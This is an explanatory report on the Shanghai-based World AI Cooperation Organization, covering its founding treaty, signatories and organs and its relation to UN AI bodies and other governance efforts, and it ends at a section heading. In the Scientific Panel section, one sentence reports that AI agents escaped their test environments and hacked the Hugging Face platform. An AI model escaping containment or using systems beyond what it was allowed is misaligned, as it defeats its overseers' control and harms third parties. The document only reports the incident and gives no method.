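# How the World AI Cooperation Organization relates to the United Nations and other international AI governance efforts

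## How WAICO came about and which bodies were already at work on AI

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai. States create such organizations by treaty and give them their own organs and legal personality, so that they can make agreements in their own name. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty on 16 July 2026 at a ceremony that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

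Other bodies already had similar aims. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, all 193 UN member states had met in Geneva ten days earlier for the UN's own forum on AI governance, the first AI meeting to include every one of them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, had issued AI principles in 2019. The G7 had a code of conduct for AI developers, and the United States had its own partnership on chips and AI. The number of existing bodies raises the question of what a new one is for. The day after the signing, a reporter from the Shanghai outlet Pengpai News asked the Chinese foreign ministry how the organization relates to the AI platforms under the UN, according to a translated account on Webull.

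### From a 2023 initiative to a treaty

Before proposing WAICO, China pursued AI governance through policy statements and work inside the UN. In 2023 it proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, which created no institution. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) summarizes the initiative as a call for an open, inclusive and fair approach to developing and governing AI.

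The next year China turned to capacity building, which means the training, technology, computing access and advice that help a country develop and use AI. It secured a General Assembly resolution on the subject, adopted by consensus, and formed a group of friendly countries at the UN to promote it. It also published an action plan for spreading AI skills and tools to developing countries. *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (李 and 谢, 2026), published by the China News Service, reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun reviewed this record on 26 October 2026 and then invited more countries to join WAICO. The ministry thus presents the new organization as a continuation of work that China started at the UN.

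Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a yearly trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. The government was already considering Shanghai for the headquarters, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), a repost of a text from state news agency Xinhua. The audience included Amandeep Singh Gill, a UN under-secretary-general, and ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries. The conference also adopted a Global AI Governance Action Plan, a general appeal for joint work on AI development and governance. *Global Solidarity in the AI Era*, an account from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, lists several smaller launches alongside the plan, including a governance centre and an initiative on open-source cooperation.

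Li argued mainly that AI governance looked fragmented and that countries needed to coordinate and align their rules, China Daily reported. A new organization reduces fragmentation if the members of the older bodies join it, or if it works closely with those bodies. Otherwise it adds one more separate body, so Li's argument can be used against the proposal as well as for it.

Xi Jinping presented the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. According to an account reposted by Fudan University, this was the first time China's top leader had formally put it to a multilateral summit. Xi said the organization should supply AI as a public good through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. This brief went beyond capacity building to include rules and standards, areas where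 Western governments had been active for years. Donald Trump did not attend, having flown back to Washington after meeting Xi. Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit* (2025) contrasted Xi's appeal with the American government's rejection of international AI regulation.

Little news followed until 17 June 2026, when Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented a white paper on global governance in Beijing. He said that China was speeding up its preparations and that all parties were welcome to join (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement a month later. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, together with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China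 is one of the 29 (Forum Macao, *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation*, 2026).

Xi announced the new organization the next day at the opening of the 2026 conference. He called it an answer to the call of the Global South, a loose political term for developing and emerging countries. Guterres, at the same event, called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents WAICO as the world's first intergovernmental organization for AI. This is true only in the narrow sense that the joint partnership on AI that governments had been running since 2020 sits within the OECD and has no treaty of its own.

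China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) that eight more countries signed over two days at the end of July. Together with the first 29, that makes 37. By 9 November the ministry was referring to 38 founding members, without naming the latest.

| Date | Total | New signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | 29 | China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and 23 others |
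| 30 July 2026 | 30 | Dominica |
| 31 July 2026 | 37 | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Viet Nam |
| By 9 November 2026 | 38 | One more country |

These are counts of signatories. A signatory becomes a party, bound by the treaty, only after completing further steps such as ratification. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists the vote alongside others, including those on a law against cross-border corruption and a revised Water Law. The decision, 全国人大常委会's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is one sentence long and contains no reservation or comment.

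China was the first country to ratify the treaty, Guo said on 9 November, according to a Xinhua report by 曹 and 孙 (2026), *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported the same news in Brazil, which has also signed. The ministry calls all 38 signatories "founding members", although signing does not bind a country to the treaty as ratification does. WAICO was still being set up in November 2026, and Guo said that China would keep working to get it running as a body in its own right, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

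### The bodies that were there first

The UN has two AI processes of its own, both stemming from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in 2024. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Scientific Panel), a group of 40 experts from all five UN regions who assess the evidence on AI. It presented its first report in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicize the evidence.

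The other process is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, or UN Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva in July 2026. All member states take part, as do companies, researchers and civil society. It meets again in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet given it a mandate beyond that session. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can bind a government.

The OECD's 2019 AI principles were the first that governments agreed on. They are a recommendation without legal force, and countries outside the OECD can also adhere to them. The OECD also hosts the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which dates from 2020 and brings member governments together with a large community of experts. To join, a country must commit to a set of shared values and pay €20,000 a year, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. China's invitation to join WAICO, at least as Wang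 and Guo have worded it in public, includes no such conditions.

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD runs a framework for companies to report how they apply the code, and an updated version came out in May 2026. But the process may be losing political weight. Tanner and colleagues note that the texts G7 leaders adopted at Évian in June 2026 left it out.

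AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that do more technical work, testing advanced AI models and studying their risks. In 2024 several governments linked their institutes in an international network, whose members compare methods and test models together. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The network makes no binding rules, and much of its members' influence comes from their access to AI companies. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

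The AI summits have no fixed membership. A host government invites other states, companies and researchers, and the summit usually produces a joint statement, which is a political commitment that no one can enforce. The series began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Paris statement of February 2025 lists six priorities (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). WAICO's supporters could endorse both the first, which is to make AI more accessible and so reduce digital divides, and the last, which is to coordinate international governance.

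Pax Silica is the newest of these efforts apart from WAICO, and the most openly strategic. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, the EU and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The declaration that partners sign is nonbinding, but Tanner and colleagues describe a call for proposals, with grants of $1 million to $50 million, for a system to track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. The United States and 34 other nations also signed a separate statement from the summit in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

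Binding law on AI is rare. The chief example is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a European human rights organization, which opened for signature in September 2024. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the convention legally requires its parties to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system, and the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have endorsed it. WAICO is also based on a treaty, but a treaty can set up an organization without setting any rules about AI.

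### What would count as complementarity, overlap or rivalry

Tanner and colleagues write that China has ambitions to build "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". Chinese officials speak of meeting the needs of developing countries. Both descriptions could be accurate, but checking either one requires clearly defined terms and some idea of what would count as evidence.

Complementarity means that two bodies do different work, or that one body's work feeds into the other's. One sign would be a WAICO training course built on the UN Scientific Panel's findings. Another would be a project that WAICO and a UN agency fund and run together. Friendly words at a ceremony are much weaker evidence, because speakers can say them without committing to anything.

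Two bodies overlap when both have a mandate for the same task, whether or not they conflict. Overlap is the easiest relation to establish because it only requires comparing texts. If WAICO's founding agreement and another body's mandate both assign work on technical standards, for example, the two overlap. This can be harmless, since two organizations may train officials in different countries without interfering with each other. It can also waste money or leave a small foreign ministry without enough staff to attend all the meetings.

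Rivalry means that one body gains members, authority or adoption of its rules and another loses out as a result. Signing WAICO's agreement does not by itself take anything from the OECD or Washington. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. The signs of rivalry are a government that leaves one body or turns down its invitation after joining another, a regulator that replaces one set of standards with a competing set, or a sponsor that makes its partners choose between bodies. Officials who campaign against another body show that they want or fear rivalry, but their campaign can fail.

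The same two bodies can have more than one of these relations, most likely in capacity building. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A body that offers training and computing access therefore offers what governments say they most want. If WAICO and the UN both offer it, they overlap. If they divide the countries or subjects between them, they also complement each other. If ministries start taking WAICO's courses and stop attending the UN's, the two are rivals, even if the officials involved all keep praising the other side. WAICO was still in preparation in November 2026, with mandates and speeches to compare but hardly any conduct, so claims of overlap are better supported than claims that the two bodies complement each other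 or are rivals.

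## What the founding agreement sets up, and why WAICO is not a UN body

WAICO's mandate comes from its founding agreement, a treaty that governments concluded outside the UN. The agreement covers purposes, basic principles, functions, structure, decision procedure and membership, according to 孙 and 周 (2026) in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a Xinhua report published three days after the signing. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, gives a fuller outline in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* and lists a copy of the agreement among its sources. This outline still omits several clauses that determine who controls an organization, most importantly the voting rule.

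### Purposes and functions

WAICO's purposes are broad. The Chinese foreign ministry emphasizes cooperation and global governance, and SESEC also mentions closing the gap between countries in digital technology and AI, keeping the environment for AI development open and non-discriminatory, and reducing risks. Chinese diplomats often use "non-discriminatory" when they criticize American limits on chip exports, so the word may be a criticism of those limits here too.

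The functions matter more when comparing WAICO with other bodies, because they describe what the organization may do. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists three main ones: harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems able to work with one another, and supporting an open-source ecosystem, in which developers share their code and models. RCC is an association of communications authorities from post-Soviet countries, six of which signed the agreement. The work on standards is the most likely of the three to duplicate what other bodies already do.

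Officials have chosen different priorities for WAICO's future work. 孙 and 周 report that the first is capacity building through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. WAICO is also supposed to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, and encourage industrial projects and shared open-source work. Chinese companies would be natural suppliers, which gives this task a commercial side that the UN's Panel and Dialogue lack. The last priority is to support the UN, partly by carrying out the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

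Standards are missing from these priorities, although RCC puts them first among the functions. The two lists are compatible because a function in a treaty permits an organization to do something, whether immediately, later or never. Priorities can change without an amendment, so a government that wants to know whether WAICO will work on standards should look at the functions, whatever officials say about the first few years.

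Neither list includes a power to make rules that bind countries. 孙 and 周 describe WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation. They also report that membership will not affect a country's work with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. These assurances come from unnamed sources, and the word "unnecessary" does not specify which constraints might be necessary.

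However, the way Russia joined supports the assurances. The government accepted the agreement by a decree that appeared on its legal portal on 18 November 2026, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Russia's 1995 law on treaties requires parliament to ratify any treaty on joining an international organization whose decisions legally bind the country. Since the government used a decree, it probably does not expect WAICO to issue binding decisions.

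### The Council and the Secretariat

WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. According to SESEC, the Council may also admit observers and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups as it sees fit. It could, for example, create a working group on technical standards without going back to the members for a new treaty.

The public summaries do not say whether every member has a seat on the Council or, most importantly, how the Council votes. 孙 and 周 mention a decision procedure only as one of the subjects the agreement covers, and add that members will follow the principles of sovereign equality, mutual respect and consultation. Those principles would fit a council in which each country has one vote and decisions need consensus, but they would also fit weighted voting. Members of the International Monetary Fund are equal sovereign states too, and the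 size of their votes depends on their financial shares.

The voting rule affects how WAICO can behave toward other bodies. Under consensus, any member could block a project that would put WAICO in conflict with the OECD or an American partnership. Kazakhstan would have a reason to do so because it also belongs to Pax Silica. Under a simple majority, no single member would have this veto. If votes depended on contributions, China would probably have the most influence, since it is the largest economy among the signatories.

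Funding can have a similar effect whatever the voting rule is. Some organizations charge their members compulsory dues, while others rely mainly on voluntary contributions, which can let large donors choose which projects go ahead. The summaries do not specify how WAICO will raise its budget, what the head of the Secretariat will be called, who will choose that person, or how long the term will be. The head of a secretariat usually hires the staff and prepares the papers that governments discuss, so it would matter a good deal whether the host government appoints that person or all members elect them.

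Any state can join, according to SESEC. It is unclear whether a new member only has to notify the organization or needs the Council's approval. The conditions for leaving are also unclear. If the agreement has no withdrawal clause, general treaty law allows a member to leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the member must give twelve months' notice.

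Observer status is open to non-member states and intergovernmental organizations, so the United States, the UN or the OECD could observe without joining if the Council agreed. SESEC's outline does not mention companies, universities or civil society groups as possible observers, although they might take part in working groups. On this evidence, WAICO is multilateral, meaning states run it. The UN Global Dialogue is more multistakeholder, since groups other than governments have a formal role in it.

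### From signature to a working organization

WAICO did not yet legally exist when Chinese leaders announced in July 2026 that it had come into being. 孙 and 周 describe the agreement as a foundation for the organization's formal establishment, which implies that this was still to come. A treaty has to enter into force first, normally after a set number of signatories ratify it.

The summaries do not give that number for WAICO. If a treaty has no rule on this, general treaty law requires all the states that negotiated it to consent, but founding treaties usually set a lower threshold. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Beijing-based bank that China also launched, needed ten ratifications from countries that together held at least half of the initial capital. Its founders signed the treaty in June 2015, and it entered into force that December. WAICO's agreement was less than five months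 old in early December 2026, so it was not unusually slow.

Russia's case shows how these steps work. A government order approving the signature appeared on 17 July, the day after the ceremony, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026). For the next four months Russia was a signatory, with only a general duty not to defeat the purpose of the treaty. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin then signed the decree accepting the agreement, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Acceptance has the same effect as ratification under international law.

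The decree also instructs the Russian foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, so China is probably the depositary, the government that keeps the original treaty and records which countries have consented to it. A depositary's role is administrative, and it must act impartially. But China, rather than the UN, is likely to be the first to know when enough countries have ratified the treaty.

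China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam signed the agreement on 31 July. A country that signs still has to ratify or accept the agreement, as most of the first 29 signatories do. SESEC instead writes that eight countries, including these five, "acceded" after the ceremony. Accession is a single step by which a country that did not sign a treaty becomes bound by it, so eight accessions would have put WAICO much closer to starting work.

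Of the 38 signatories, only China (which ratified in early November) and Russia are publicly known to have finished their domestic procedures. Other governments may have done so with less publicity. Neither China nor Russia described the treaty as in force. On 9 November, Guo said China's ratification showed its commitment to the "preparatory process", 曹 and 孙 reported.

WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance when SESEC wrote about it after the July signings. Public reports up to early December 2026 name no head of the Secretariat and give no staff numbers, budget or date for a first Council meeting. They don't mention a provisional secretariat either, although 孙 and 周 report that China would work with the other founding members to get the organization running soon. Other bodies therefore have no counterpart at WAICO to divide up the work with, and must deal with the Chinese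 government.

### Five legal positions in relation to the UN

International bodies can be legally tied to the UN in several ways, or not at all. The UN Charter, its founding treaty, sets up the UN's principal organs and allows them to create others. Article 57 concerns specialized agencies, which are separate organizations with their own treaties, members and budgets. Other organizations cooperate with the UN under agreements outside Article 57, or are observers in the General Assembly.

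| Legal position | How a body gets it | Example | What the UN can expect from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN organ or a body that one creates | The Charter or a UN resolution | UN Scientific Panel | Work on terms that the UN sets |
| Specialized agency | A treaty, then an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council that the Assembly approves | ITU | Regular reports and a response to UN recommendations |
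| Related organization | A treaty, then a cooperation agreement with the UN | International Atomic Energy Agency | Whatever the agreement contains, here including yearly reports |
| General Assembly observer | An Assembly resolution | OECD | No reports; the observer may attend but not vote |
| No formal tie | No UN decision needed | G7 | Nothing beyond voluntary contact |

WAICO belongs in the last row. The treaty describes it as an independent organization, and the Chinese business outlet Caixin describes it as operating outside the UN system (*China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Unlike the G7, which has no founding treaty, WAICO is designed to have permanent organs, which can negotiate an agreement with the UN once they exist.

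WAICO differs even more from the UN's own AI bodies. The General Assembly created the Panel and settled the terms of the Dialogue in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. No country had to ratify anything, and the Assembly can change the terms with another resolution. It cannot amend WAICO's treaty, choose the head of its Secretariat or approve its budget. WAICO has no claim on UN funds and cannot speak for the UN's 193 members.

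WAICO could move up the table later. Observer status would be the easiest step, since the General Assembly grants it to intergovernmental organizations that work on matters of interest to the Assembly, which clearly include AI. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank became an observer in 2018, within three years of opening. A cooperation agreement would take more negotiation, but it would be better evidence that WAICO complements the UN, because it could include regular reports or joint projects.

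WAICO would find it much harder to become a specialized agency. Article 57 requires an agency to have been founded by an agreement between governments and to have "wide international responsibilities" in an economic, social or related field. WAICO meets the first condition on paper and could argue that it meets the second. However, the Economic and Social Council and the Assembly would both have to consent, and no organization has gained this status since the World Tourism Organization in 2003. ITU, a specialized agency that already works on AI standards and training, might object to a second body with similar tasks.

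Xinhua's reporting does not suggest any of this is under way. 孙 and 周 write that the members will "explore" cooperation with the UN and other international and regional organizations. If a UN agency became an observer at WAICO, WAICO's position in the table would not change either. The agency could follow the Council's meetings, but WAICO would still have no seat at the UN and no duty to it.

### The reference to the UN Charter

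According to the official English summary of the agreement, WAICO "follows the purposes of the UN Charter". The Chinese wording reported in *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (冯 and 唐, 2026) has the same meaning and also refers only to purposes. SESEC's wording is "purposes and principles", and RCC mentions only principles.

The UN Charter lists the UN's purposes and principles separately. The purposes, in Article 1, are to maintain peace, develop friendly relations between nations, cooperate on economic, social and humanitarian problems, and serve as a centre where countries can harmonize their actions. The principles, in Article 2, are closer to rules of conduct and include sovereign equality and the ban on the use of force. They also bar the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, a limit that governments wary of outside rules on AI would welcome.

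Neither article creates a duty to report to the UN. In the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, one clause requires the agency to act in accordance with the purposes and principles of the UN, and a separate clause requires it to send the General Assembly a report every year. The second clause would be unnecessary if the first already implied a duty to report. The opening lines of the OECD's founding convention also refer to the purposes of the United Nations, but the OECD is not a UN body.

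The phrase still has some legal use. Lawyers interpret a treaty in light of its stated aims, and the purposes in Article 1 include respect for human rights. A member could therefore object that a WAICO project on mass surveillance, for example, went against the organization's own treaty. The objection would have little force without a way to pursue it, and the summaries describe no procedure for settling disputes.

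The phrase adds very little for the member countries. All the named signatories belong to the UN, and Article 103 of the Charter already gives their Charter duties priority over their duties under any other treaty. Article 102 requires UN members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them, so they will have to register the WAICO agreement once it is in force. Registration is a formality that also applies to trade deals and border treaties, and it gives an organization no place in the UN system.

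The promise to support the UN and carry out the Global Digital Compact is more specific, since it refers to a text that all UN members adopted. 孙 and 周 describe it as one of WAICO's work priorities. The UN could therefore welcome WAICO's help with the Compact, but would have no legal means to demand it.

### What Guterres's attendance conferred

António Guterres did not sign the agreement. The official account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names some of the representatives who signed for their countries, then lists Guterres among the attendees, with guests from other states and international organizations. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets UN secretary-general* (2026) reports that he was in China to "witness" the ceremony. The ministry used the same verb for its assistant minister, Liu Bin, at the signings on 31 July. A witness at a ceremony takes on no obligations under the treaty.

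Guterres also could not have made WAICO part of the UN by signing a document. The Charter makes the Secretary-General the UN's chief administrative officer. He can negotiate on the UN's behalf, but member states decide on observers, specialized agencies and new UN bodies. A Secretary-General's presence therefore does not give a new organization a UN mandate, UN money or a seat at the UN.

Guterres's presence did have political value. It gave China a picture of the UN's most senior official at the launch, which may reassure governments that hesitate to join a body based in Shanghai. It also makes it harder to argue that UN leaders see WAICO as a threat. He could have sent a deputy or a written message, so his decision to come in person suggests that he wanted to treat the project as important.

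Guterres met Wang Yi the day after the signing and, according to Xinhua, offered the UN's support for WAICO. This is a Chinese summary of a private conversation. Foreign coverage of the launch has also drawn on Xinhua, including *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, a report from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Even if the summary is exact, Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will be free to keep the offer, narrow it or let it lapse.

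## WAICO as a supplement to the UN's AI work

On 17 July 2026, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry how WAICO relates to the UN's AI platforms. Spokesman Lin Jian replied that China was committed to AI governance under the UN framework, had promoted the General Assembly's resolution on capacity building and supported the Global Digital Compact, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). These points all concern China's own relations with the UN, so they did not directly answer the question. Lin did not mention the UN Scientific Panel or the UN Global Dialogue, or explain which tasks WAICO would leave to them.

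When Foreign Minister Wang Yi met Guterres the same day, he named three purposes for WAICO: AI development that benefits everyone, help for the Global South, and support for the UN's "primary role" in AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres*, 2026). Two weeks later, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, briefed representatives of more than 70 countries and organizations in New York. He said China would consult other countries through the UN on the major questions of AI governance, and called WAICO a "concrete response" to what the Global South wants (China Daily, 2026).

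Chinese diplomats often call the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, used the phrase at the first session of the Dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated it on 28 September, when a reporter asked whether a new AI dialogue between China and the United States meant Beijing had changed its approach. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that Guo defended both the UN's role and the talks with Washington. Calling the UN the main channel therefore gives it priority but leaves China free to work through others, such as WAICO or a bilateral dialogue.

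Together, these statements present WAICO as a supplement that gives practical help to countries lacking AI technology, while governments discuss AI at the UN. But Lin also repeated the broader ambition Xi had set out at the APEC summit, which includes aligning countries' governance rules and technical standards. The General Assembly made the alignment of governance rules one of the Dialogue's subjects, so WAICO would go beyond practical help if it took this up.

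### What Guterres said in Shanghai

Guterres mentioned WAICO in one sentence of his speech at the World AI Conference. According to the UN's text, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026), he called the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative a strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership, and added that "WAICO is its natural development". He thus presented WAICO as an outgrowth of Chinese policy. He did not describe it as part of the UN's work or say what the UN expected from it.

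Guterres went on to say that every nation needs a seat at the table, and that "the table has now been built" through the UN Global Dialogue. Xinhua quoted his remarks about WAICO and the seat, but left out the sentence that identified the table. Someone who read only Xinhua's report could easily conclude that the table was WAICO.

An automatic transcript of the speech, *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*, confirms that Guterres said the sentence about WAICO. In the transcript, he also says that the table "is now being built", a more modest claim for the Dialogue than the one in the prepared text.

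Guterres then asked his audience to support two UN projects for developing countries: a network of training centres and a Global Fund for AI. He did not ask WAICO to run or finance either. He also praised his hosts, calling China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success" and commending its rules on renewable power for data centres.

The UN did not clarify the remark that day. In the UN's *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, deputy spokesman Farhan Haq summarized the speech without mentioning WAICO, and no reporter asked about it. Guterres's reported offer to support WAICO comes from the Chinese account of his meeting with Wang, so the UN's own record of the day contains approval of WAICO but no commitment to support it.

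### The UN Scientific Panel

The General Assembly set the terms for both UN bodies in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), and limited their work to non-military AI. The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. UN employees may not serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

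The Panel's job is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must produce one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. It can also produce briefs on particular themes. Its co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year.

An annual report is fast for a body of this kind. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment and its biodiversity counterpart about three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Those longer cycles give outside experts time to review drafts more thoroughly than a yearly schedule allows, but an AI report that took six years would describe systems no longer in use.

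The UN General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and European countries voted in favour. China therefore supported the panel while preparing WAICO.

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, and its first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The preliminary report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that governments need evidence to regulate well, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

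Two of the Panel's findings bear directly on WAICO's work. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the report, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. The Panel also concluded that the AI divide concerns both who can use the technology and who can influence its development. A country can gain access by importing a finished AI service, but it needs engineers, infrastructure and capable regulators to influence how AI develops.

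In September the Panel added a brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It described how agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July and hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face (Joris de Mooij, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026). Diplomats had a UN account of the incident within about two months.

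### The dispute over the Panel's independence

A week after the report appeared, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the Panel's independence. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026) examines the Panel's ties to industry and governments. The Panel names its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. It does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. Nor had it published its members' individual interests. Resolution 79/325 requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest but does not require anyone to publish those disclosures.

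The critics also say that the Panel relied heavily on data from AI companies to describe what AI can do, after warning that these companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. They say it played down disagreements among its members, although its mandate includes documenting them, and that its secretariat sits in a UN office with its own policy goals. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this proves that funders or companies captured the Panel. They want it to publish its methods, its disagreements and its members' interests, and to pool its funding so that no donor can be linked to a particular result. The critics do not oppose the idea of the Panel. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

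Governments argued about the Panel's independence when they negotiated the resolution. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the Panel and a larger part in nominating its experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The developing countries did not get that kind of control over the Panel, but WAICO offers it because states run the whole organization.

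WAICO is not a scientific competitor to the UN. Its plans include joint research, but its announced structure consists of a Council and a Secretariat, with no panel of independent experts. People would also have more reason to question the independence of a WAICO assessment of AI risks than of a UN one, because the governments on the Council would oversee the people who wrote it. WAICO would gain more from using the UN Panel's reports in its training courses than from writing its own, and the courses would bring those reports to officials in the ministries that take part.

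### The Dialogue in Geneva

The UN Global Dialogue is a discussion forum that meets for at most two days a year under Resolution 79/325, alongside other UN meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, human rights, human oversight, open-source software and how well countries' rules fit together. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Governments do not negotiate the summary line by line, so it is not binding and does not need everyone's agreement.

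The Dialogue's first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. On either count, the Dialogue drew more than four times as many countries as had signed WAICO's agreement by November.

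In the consultations before the session, governments ranked capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, IT-Online reported. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and civil society groups sent more than any other kind of participant.

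These rankings help explain WAICO's appeal, though they describe only the people and organizations that chose to write in, and a government that puts training first may still care about safety. At the UN, governments that want training and computing power have to share the agenda with companies, researchers and campaigners who mostly want to discuss safety. WAICO has made capacity building its first priority, and only governments will sit on its Council.

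Governments were divided over human rights. Ayalew and colleagues found no reference to them in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The group of friendly countries that China had formed to promote capacity building did not mention them either, nor did Türkiye or Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in human rights law. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society groups asked governments to treat the ability to protect human rights as part of capacity building, along with technical and institutional skills.

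The three legal scholars think that universal access to AI is the one theme on which the Dialogue could produce commitments. It fits the UN's work on development, and it came up repeatedly in the statements. If they are right, the Dialogue's best prospect for commitments is in the same field as WAICO's first priority.

### From the co-chairs' summary to New York

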